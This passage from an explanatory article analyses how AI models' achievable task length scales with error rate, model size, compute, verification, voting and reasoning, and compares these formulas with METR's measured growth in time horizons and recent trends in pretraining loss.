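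Limiting a rival's access to chips could keep its models' horizons shorter for as long as the limits lasted. But if a capability becomes dangerous once models pass a fixed threshold, the limits would only delay the rival, because better hardware and algorithms would eventually bring it to that threshold. The analysis assumes that these improvements reach everyone, though Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies may keep some secret, which would slow poorer developers.

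A lasting lead can also be small relative to the extra compute behind it. With the original Chinchilla exponents, the horizon grows as compute to the power of about 0.15, so a developer with ten times the compute can complete tasks that are only 42% longer. If both developers ran out of new training data, or if part of the error rate per step were impossible to remove, the horizon would have an upper limit. By the same theorem, the lead in task length of the developer with more compute would eventually disappear too.

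## Completing longer tasks without a larger model

A developer can lower the error per step without adding parameters by checking the model's work, saving verified progress, taking votes or having the model reason before it answers. If errors are independent, taking three votes on each step can lengthen the horizon as much as multiplying the parameters by 31,000. But voting removes only mistakes that vary between attempts, and models make some mistakes almost every time.

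### Checks that catch errors

Suppose a checker catches a share r of a model's wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and sends each step it catches back for one more attempt. An error remains if the checker misses it or the second attempt also fails. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give the resulting error as

ε(1 − r) + rε².

When ε is 1% and r is 90%, the error falls to 0.11% and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to about 640. If r is the same for models of every size, the check changes only the constant A. The same is true when a model repairs a fixed share of its own errors.

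The exponent changes if larger models are also better checkers. If the share of errors that the checker misses falls as B·N^(−α′), the remaining error is about AB·N^(−(α+α′)), and

N ∝ T^(1/(α+α′)).

With both exponents at 0.34, a task twice as long needs 2.8 times as many parameters, and a task ten times as long needs 30 times as many instead of 870. Allowing only one retry limits this gain, because the term rε² falls only as N^(−2α). If the checker improves faster than the model, failed second attempts eventually cause most of the errors, and further progress requires more retries.

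A checker helps less if it has the same blind spots as the model. In Anchan and Sen's formula, if half of all errors have a cause that also misleads the checker, a checker that would otherwise catch 90% of errors catches only 45%, so the horizon less than doubles.

Models can be bad at checking their own work. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total in the running-sum task before adding the next number. The Gemma3 models, which reasoned in writing, did better in early turns but collapsed sooner. The checking had filled their context window, the maximum amount of text they can handle. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

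### Checkpoints

If an agent restarts from scratch after every failure, a 1,000-step task at 99% accuracy per step takes about 23 million steps on average. Now suppose that a perfect checker examines the work every m steps, and that a failure sends the agent back only to the last verified checkpoint. With an accuracy of p per step, each stretch takes 1/p^m attempts on average, so the total is

T/p^m.

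For a fixed m, the total number of steps is proportional to T. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the 1,000-step task takes about 1,110 steps. If each check takes as much work as v steps, the total becomes T(1 + v/m)/p^m, which is lowest when m is roughly √(v/ε). If a check takes as much work as one step, the best interval at 1% error is again about ten steps, and the total rises to about 1,220.

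The model then never has to grow, however long the task is. In a related result, Majumdar finds that a perfect verifier limits the build-up of errors by checking the text at intervals and repairing it. With an imperfect checker, computation still grows roughly in proportion to the task's length, but some errors get through. If the checker misses 5% of errors, a model that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 1,390 steps. Completing longer tasks at the same reliability requires a better model or a better checker.

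Some agents already work this way. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent for engineering simulations that commits a step only if it passes a check, and otherwise revises it. In *SKILL.state* (2026), the model proposes changes to a structured record of the task, and software validates each one. The model sees only its instructions, the current record and the latest observation. Such validation can reject changes that break the rules, but it may miss wrong changes that obey them.

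### Fresh contexts and handoffs

Starting each stretch of work with a short context also helps if errors become more likely as the context grows. In a simple version of Anchan and Sen's model, the hazard rises in proportion to the length of the context, so a single agent's cumulative hazard grows roughly as T² on long tasks. If a larger model lowers the hazard by the same factor at every context length, the required size grows as T^(2/α). Handing the work to a fresh agent every few steps makes the cumulative hazard proportional to T, so the required size grows only as T^(1/α).

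Each handoff adds risk, because the summary one agent writes for the next may leave something out. Anchan and Sen illustrate the trade-off with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Its error rises from about 1% at the start to 19% at the hundredth transaction, and each handoff has about a 2% chance of causing a failure. With these numbers, a single agent completes 100 transactions 0.002% of the time. A chain of agents succeeds 5% of the time if each agent handles one transaction, and 16% of the time if each handles five.

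They also tested the model on a real ledger task. They used measurements of single agents and individual handoffs to predict that a chain of agents doing five steps each would do better than one agent on tasks of more than about ten steps. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran no tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover at about ten steps remains untested.

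Better software around the model can also help on more varied work. *StateM* (2026) describes a system that tracks an agent's progress and enforces rules drawn from earlier runs. The system raised GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 83.1% to 92.1% without changing the model. This cut the failure rate by more than half. Achieving the same reduction with a larger model would take over eight times the parameters if failures fell as N^(−0.34). The gain may be smaller on tasks that have less in common with the earlier runs.

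### Voting on each step

Voting needs no checker. The software asks the model for the same step several times and keeps the most common answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3ε² − 2ε³ ≈ 0.03%.

The 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to about 2,300, while the running cost triples. To reach the same horizon, a single larger model would need a per-step error rate 34 times lower, which takes about 31,000 times the parameters at α = 0.34.

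The error of a three-way vote falls as ε², so it falls with model size as N^(−2α). A task twice as long then needs 2.8 times as many parameters. With five votes, the error falls as N^(−3α) and the factor is 2.0.

If the number of votes can grow, the model can stay the same size. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule that keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes. In the worst case, all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, which then wins with probability

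ε^k/(ε^k + (1 − ε)^k) ≈ (ε/(1 − ε))^k.

For T steps to succeed with probability q, T times this error must be about ln(1/q), so

k ≈ ln(T/ln(1/q))/ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The required lead k grows only as the logarithm of T. Each step takes about k/(1 − 2ε) samples, so total compute grows as T·ln T. Going from a million steps to two million multiplies compute by about 2.1. Using a larger model with one answer per step would instead multiply it by about 15 at α = 0.34.

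| Method, at 1% error per answer | Error per step | 50% horizon | Average answers per step | Growth in N with the same effect, at α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1% | 69 steps | 1 | – |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 2,300 steps | 3 | 31,000 times |
| Lead of two votes | 0.01% | 6,800 steps | 2.0 | 720,000 times |
| Lead of three votes | 0.0001% | 670,000 steps | 3.1 | 530 billion times |

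Accepting an answer once it leads by two votes takes less computation and works better than always collecting three votes, because the software asks for more answers only when the first two disagree.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments they cite, leading reasoning models reliably solved puzzles with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

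The MAKER system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage. Each call gave the model the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and the model replied with only the next move and the new positions. The system accepted a move once it led every other candidate by three votes. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The model's error was around 0.1% on replies of normal length. At that rate, it would have essentially no chance of completing a million steps if it gave only one answer per step. The voting formula gives a 35% chance if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and a 99.9% chance if it must lead by three.

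The run took more than three million calls. Nearly all of the cost came from the first three answers to each step, because few steps needed more. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated what it would cost with several models. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors and gpt-4.1-nano cost less per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models they compared. They estimate that choosing it saved thousands of dollars. A reasoning model with a higher price per token would have cost more even if it never made a mistake.

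The result depends heavily on knowing how to divide the task. Every prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and the only other information the model needed was the current positions. Each step also had one right answer, so the software could count votes by looking for exact matches. Voting on longer stretches is much more expensive because two long answers rarely match exactly. By the paper's cost formula, at 1% error per step, voting on stretches of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

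Meyerson and colleagues present the experiment as a test of carrying out a plan, not of finding one. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They also tried a version for multiplying large numbers, in which agents propose ways to split the problem and vote on them. They describe the early results as promising, but the million-step run does not show that models can break open-ended work into such small steps.

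*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of the more general principle that cross-checking small subtasks can keep errors from building up in a deep task. The paper's theory covers checks that follow fixed rules, so it does not directly describe votes between random samples.

### Why voting often helps less

Voting worked far less well in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where it helped Gemma3-12B only slightly, and much less than written reasoning with the same number of tokens. Voting may have worked better in the Hanoi experiment because each call started afresh and the model could write up to 750 tokens, whereas Gemma had to answer immediately, with all its earlier answers in view.

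A vote also fails when the samples make the same mistake. Suppose that with probability ρ all samples share one outcome, right or wrong, and that otherwise they are independent. Anchan and Sen show that the error after many votes then approaches

ρε

instead of zero. With ε at 1% and ρ at 10%, a majority of three has an error of 0.13% and a 50% horizon of about 550 steps, compared with 2,300 for independent votes. No number of votes could extend it beyond about 690. If ρ is the same for larger models, this limit falls only as N^(−α). For long enough tasks, voting then changes the constant but leaves the size exponent at 1/α.

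The correlation between samples does not determine exactly how much error remains after many votes, because correlated errors can follow different patterns. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, each sample has a 5.5% error and the correlation is 0.12. The remaining error would be 0.7% if the samples sometimes share one outcome, but other patterns with the same correlation could leave anything from zero to about 3%.

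MAKER had some shared errors too. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same step. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The model was especially likely to be wrong when its answer was long or badly formatted. Discarding these answers reduced shared errors.

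Voting helps less in competition mathematics. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.3 between errors, eight votes are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Giving each voter a different strategy to make the errors less alike did not help, and the model's ability mattered much more.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

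### Slips and missing abilities

Voting can make a model almost perfect if it has a 1% chance of error on every step. It does nothing for a model that is always right on 99% of steps and always fails on the rest, even though both models have an average error of 1%.

Voting can even lower accuracy when one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further. A checker that recognises the right answer would still help, because the model would produce that answer at least once in ten attempts 99.4% of the time.

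Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, found an error of this kind. They gave models a list of equalities between variables, such as a = b and b = c, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. With thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong about 4% of the time when the list stated the equality directly, 58% when the answer took two links, and 85% when it took three. The right answer in these cases was always yes, because any two variables joined by a chain are equal. At three links, a majority vote over independent answers would therefore be wrong even more often than a single answer.

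Many tasks contain a mixture of slips and near-impossible problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues analysed up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially as this predicts. Averaged over all the problems, the failure rate fell only as a power law in n.

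The average falls more slowly because, after many attempts, almost all remaining failures come from a few problems with an extremely small p. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), so 9% of problems remain unsolved after ten attempts and 1% after 100. A problem with p = 50% has only a 0.1% chance of failing all ten attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average falls as n^(−b) if the share of problems with success rates near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small.

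If the steps of a long task vary in the same way, retries become expensive. The expected number of unsolved steps is proportional to T·n^(−b), so keeping it constant requires

n ∝ T^(1/b).

With b = 0.5, a task twice as long needs four times as many attempts on its hardest steps, and total compute also rises about fourfold. When every step has the same chance of success, the number of attempts needed per step grows only as the logarithm of the task length T.

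Training can make retries more effective. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) finds that, in a simplified theoretical model, more training examples raise the exponent b until it reaches a limit set by the problems themselves. Levi recommends using compute for training until b reaches that limit, and for more attempts afterward. The theory varies the number of training examples, not parameters, so it does not show how fast missing abilities would become slips as models get larger.

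### Thinking before answering

Reasoning in writing can let a model do tasks that it fails when it answers at once. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, which has about 670 billion parameters, could not reach that accuracy with four numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of the same model, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

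By the formula, going from four steps to 100 through size alone would take about 13,000 times as many parameters at α = 0.34. But the formula may not apply here, because thinking changes how the model does the task. A model that answers at once has to do all the additions in one pass through its layers, while a model that thinks first can write them out one at a time and refer back to each result. Thinking also removed the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in other models.

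Written reasoning and voting both use more computation on each answer. Anchan and Sen show that, given enough computation, voting is better if the samples share fewer errors than one long line of reasoning would leave, and reasoning is better otherwise. This fits the running-sum result if most of Gemma's errors came from answering too quickly, since the samples would then tend to share them.

*Exstill* (2026) cites an experiment by Snell and colleagues in which extra computation at answer time let a small model outperform one 14 times its size on problems the small model could already solve some of the time. At α = 0.34, a model 14 times larger would have a horizon about 2.5 times as long.

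More recent tests show that thinking models can work through long chains of steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The calculation took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next without changing a digit. The model uses only about 5.5 billion of its parameters for each token.

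On the more successful of two hosting services, 34 of the model's runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were right. If the error rate was the same on every call, it was about 0.25%. Another 71 runs ended without a code, some because the researchers stopped them during development. Counting all 71 as failures raises the estimate to about 0.8% per call.

Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. When Pai and Xian removed it, the model almost always failed. Moving the same text from the reasoning channel to an ordinary message did not help, and those runs usually broke down within the first 12 to 24 calls.

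In a harder version, other copies of the model did the arithmetic, with three votes on each operation. The votes corrected most arithmetic slips, but the main model still sometimes passed on a wrong number. It also skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation in seven long runs, which looked less like a random slip. Voting on the arithmetic cannot prevent that, because the main model never sends the skipped operations to the copies.

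Thinking lowered the error in the equality puzzles too, but did not stop it from rising with length. On puzzles with 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2's highest error fell from over 90% to about 1% with thinking turned on. For an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, the error was 0.04% at three links and 0.78% at seven, a 20-fold rise. A constant error per link would have raised it only 2.3-fold. Longer chains may also be harder to find among the other equalities, so the rise does not show that the model became more likely to err on each link as it worked.

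Longer reasoning does not always improve results. *LEAPS* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of changes in very long inputs. Raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but even 32,000 tokens were not enough to solve the tasks. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles, the models that thought longer generally did worse. GPT-6 Astra scored highest and averaged 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used about 24,000 and succeeded 32% of the time. These puzzles are not long tasks, but the results show that a weaker model cannot always compensate by thinking longer.

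## The formula compared with the growth of AI task lengths

METR estimates that the length of the software tasks that the best AI models complete half the time has grown more than a hundredfold since GPT-4. If only model size had changed, a hundredfold gain at α = 0.34 would have required about 760,000 times as many parameters. Models have probably grown about tenfold at most, so most of the gain must have other causes.

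### How fast horizons have grown

In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The estimate combines measurements of recent models on METR's enlarged task set, Time Horizon 1.1, with its older measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Growth has been faster since 2023. The last column below shows how fast parameter counts would have had to grow if they alone produced each trend.

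| Period | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in horizon per year | Growth in N per year, at α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times | 45 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times | 290 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 4,300 times |

The most recent horizons are very uncertain. Lee reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model completed some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few failures to set an upper limit. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR kept adding models to its chart until Claude Mythos in May 2026.

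The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its collection, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The ratio between the two horizons therefore rose from 26 to 61. Under the formula, a horizon 26 times as long requires about 14,000 times as many parameters, and one 61 times as long requires about 180,000 times as many. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

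### How much larger the models are

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models. By a widely repeated but unconfirmed estimate, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and uses about 280 billion of them for each token. Outside estimates put its training compute at around 2 × 10^25 operations.

Training compute puts a rough limit on the size of some newer models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Since training takes about 6ND operations, a model within that limit can use at most about 900 billion parameters per token if it is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 400 billion if it is trained on 100. If the estimate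 for GPT-4 is right, these models use at most about three times as many parameters per token as GPT-4 did.

Some models may be larger. Anthropic priced Claude Mythos at about five times the rate for its earlier Opus models, so it may be about five times their size. Even so, a tenfold increase in size since GPT-4 is a generous assumption for most models. At α = 0.34, that increase would lengthen the horizon 2.2-fold, which is only about 1.1 of the 6.6 doublings in a hundredfold gain.

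Neither a different published exponent nor more training text would close the gap. With an exponent of 0.52, the highest that researchers have fitted to loss, a hundredfold gain in horizon would still take about 7,000 times as many parameters. By the Chinchilla formula, ten times the parameters and ten times the data would together only double Chinchilla's horizon.

### Gains from training, thinking and tools

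A model's horizon can become much longer without better pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal pretraining losses, but when METR ran both on its new tasks with the same software, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes and o3 about two hours. By the formula, that gain would take roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before it answers or acts.

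Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up at about the time developers began releasing reasoning models. Developers also used more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer during the same months, so we cannot tell from the timing how much each change contributed. Progress did not speed up on one measure, WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, some of the gain in METR's horizons may depend on agents being able to run their work, see what fails and try again.

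The acceleration also came at different times for different developers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024 and still updated) examines each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research, but agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. In either case, a trend fitted across several companies can change slope because one company adopts a new method, even if no model gets larger.

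### Horizon as a power of effective compute

Since training methods matter so much, a forecast needs to include them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this by replacing parameters with effective compute. This is training compute, C, multiplied by a factor M for how efficiently current algorithms use it. They begin by assuming only that the horizon, T, is some smooth function of M·C. It follows that

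growth rate of T = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of M),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

They then assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

dM/dt ∝ M^(1−b)·E^λ.

A positive b means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of M settles at λ/b times that of E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of all research compute, then

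growth rate of T = γ(1 + λ/b) × growth rate of research compute.

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, γ must then have been constant too, which is possible only if

T ∝ (M·C)^γ.

This has the same form as the law Fogelson and colleagues derived from compounding errors, but it requires no assumption about steps or errors. It also implies that halving the growth rate of research compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

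Two steady trends over the same six years are weak evidence that one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested whether the horizon follows a power law in compute when the algorithms stay the same. They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ mainly in training compute. For most of the 30 data points, they estimated the horizon from scores on other benchmarks. They also had direct measurements of the Llama models on METR's tasks, though these were done less carefully than METR's usual measurements.

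On log-log axes, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude in compute. Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The lines levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text. The Chinchilla formula predicts such a levelling-off. For about 15 trillion training tokens, it gives the three models reducible losses of about 0.26, 0.17 and 0.13 nats. If the horizon is inversely proportional to reducible loss, the first increase in size lengthens it by 55% and the second by only 28%.

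To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, and then the least compute that could have reached that loss with the best mix of parameters and data. Using this adjusted compute raised the R² to 0.949. The correction depends on the accuracy of the Chinchilla formula, which fits some sets of training runs better than others. A curve whose slope could change fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and its slope fell as compute rose. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

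They estimate γ at about 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute. The Chinchilla exponents imply a γ of about 0.15, which would require about 91 times the compute. With a γ of 0.454, if parameters and data grow by equal factors, doubling the horizon takes about 2.1 times as much of each.

Errors on practical tasks may fall faster than reducible loss. In Siraj and Barbati's energy experiment, for example, the error exponents for Qwen3 models were about 0.5 and 1.2. Horizons estimated from other benchmarks may also rise faster with compute than horizons measured on long tasks.

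### How fast algorithms must improve

Once we know γ, we can estimate algorithmic progress from the growth in horizons that compute does not explain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms, including better training after pretraining, multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 each year. Their 95% interval, from about 1.9 to 37, accounts for uncertainty in both METR's data and γ, but γ comes from only two model families.

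In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses their analysis to attribute 46% of the growth in horizons to algorithms, with a range of 31% to 71%, and the rest to compute. Tadepalli also cites evidence from the prices of open models that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. This figure concerns the cost of running models, not of training them, so its agreement with the first may be a coincidence. Estimates of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten across the sources Tadepalli considers.

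The estimate of 3.5-fold a year seems too low for the period since GPT-4. At γ = 0.454, a hundredfold longer horizon takes about 25,000 times the effective compute. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a model trained on 10^26 used five times as much raw compute. Better methods would then have to supply the remaining factor of 5,000 in about three years, or roughly 17-fold a year. That is within the interval of Whitfill and colleagues, but far above their central estimate. With five times the raw compute and steady progress at 3.5-fold a year, the horizon would have grown about 12-fold over the same period.

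### Forecasts if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to calculate how much slower growth in compute would delay longer horizons. They took press-reported figures for OpenAI's projected spending on compute up to 2030 and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, and more slowly afterwards.

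With slower compute growth, the 50% horizon reaches one month of work in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than the trend implies. In the model, both horizons grow at the same rate, but the 80% horizon starts further behind, so more of its growth must happen after compute growth has slowed. Delays are longer for longer tasks for the same reason. If γ also falls as compute rises, as in the more flexible fit, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% grows from two years to seven.

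The length of the delay also depends on how far task lengths have grown when the slowdown begins. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings beyond the 12 hours estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. If the 50% horizon doubles every 196 days, it would reach one month in early 2028. If it doubles every 131 days, it would reach one month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 is instead five hours, the lower end of its interval, the slower trend would not reach one month until late 2028.

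The forecast assumes that compute limits algorithmic research and that additional researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. When Whitfill and colleagues halved the growth of compute in a version that includes human staff, the horizon's growth slowed by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human staff alone barely changed the result.

AI that does the research itself could change the forecast much more. Tadepalli models whether AI could keep accelerating its own development while compute and human staff stay fixed. For this to happen, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does with each unit of compute must both improve fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew their inputs from published estimates. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen, and the model leaves out the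 compute needed for training and experiments. If the acceleration did happen, the forecast delays would no longer apply.

### What human time does to a fitted exponent

An exponent fitted to METR's horizons depends on how well the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for AI. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. They compared METR's assumption of a straight-line relation between human time and difficulty with two models that let the relation bend. Both models gave better predictions for tasks left out of the fit on all 12 accuracy measures. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

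A study of models whose horizons lie in the flat region, between two and 30 minutes, would overestimate the exponent. Suppose the horizon normally grows as N^0.34, but difficulty rises only a third as fast with the logarithm of human time in the flat region. The horizon there would grow as about N^1.02, so doubling it would take about twice as many parameters. A researcher who extended this result to tasks lasting several hours would greatly underestimate the model size those tasks require.

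The flat region also makes part of the gain since GPT-4 easier than it looks. A hundredfold rise from four minutes ends at 6 hours and 40 minutes. Even if getting from four minutes to 30 had required no improvement, a 13-fold rise would remain. At α = 0.34, that would take about 2,000 times as many parameters, far more than the estimated growth in model size.

Repeated runs of one model on one task add less information than the same number of independent runs. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. A fit that treats every run as independent will therefore give too narrow an interval for the exponent.

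Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track general ability better than it tracks the length of task a model can complete. Ability may be a better basis for studying the effect of model size, but it isn't measured in units of task length, so it cannot replace T in the formula. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly with length for tasks longer than those METR now has.

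Task lengths may also grow more slowly outside benchmarks. Naam reports that the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. This record covers only four months at one company. Still, if the formula's exponent is fitted to well-defined test tasks, it may not apply to work where the goal is unclear or changes along the way.

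### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

Pretraining has also sped up. OpenAI measured the loss of models from GPT-3.5 onwards on the same held-out sample of its code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to these losses and found a break in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss increased about sevenfold, from 0.022 nats to 0.156.

A scaling law with fixed constants instead predicts that the loss improves more slowly over time. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year, and so by fewer nats. Such a law can produce a sevenfold acceleration only if the growth rate of compute jumps.

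Suppose the loss was 0.90 nats at the break and the floor is 0.6. With the Chinchilla exponents, the earlier decline matches compute growing 1.6-fold a year, and the later decline matches growth of about 120-fold a year. With no floor and the exponent of 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to compute in 2020, the figures are 1.5-fold and 28-fold. Both figures for the later decline are far above the four- to fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute that Whitfill and colleagues cite.

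The constants can change because they describe models built with a particular design, text and training method. If a better method halves both A and B in the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss halves without more parameters or data. If errors fall in proportion, the horizon doubles. A forecaster using the old constants would have expected that doubling to require a model 7.7 times as large, trained on 11.9 times as much text.

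OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer gw proposes that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining. On this account, the company solved the problem around March 2026, applied the research it had accumulated, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw offers this as the default explanation rather than an established fact. If it is right, the faster decline may not last.

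The break could also be partly a measurement artefact. thezvi reports that Ord has raised this concern and that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out sample is small, but doubts that an artefact explains the change. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base on the same sample with the same tokenizer and obtained a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models are therefore not the only ones to reach such low losses on this code.

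机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and a capability score well above Claude Fable 5.2's, Anthropic's strongest released model.

Even the faster decline in loss would not by itself produce METR's trend, in which the horizon has grown almost sevenfold a year since 2023. With a loss floor of 0.6 nats, a fall from 0.90 to 0.744 nats in a year would roughly halve the reducible loss and double the horizon. A lower floor would make the gain smaller.

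The floor also affects how much the horizon should grow as loss falls further. OpenAI anticipates important new abilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 nats. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would lengthen the horizon by about 80% if the floor is 0.6, but by only 10% if the floor is zero.

METR's chart cannot yet show whether horizons began growing faster when loss began falling faster, because the last model on it appeared only about three months after the break.
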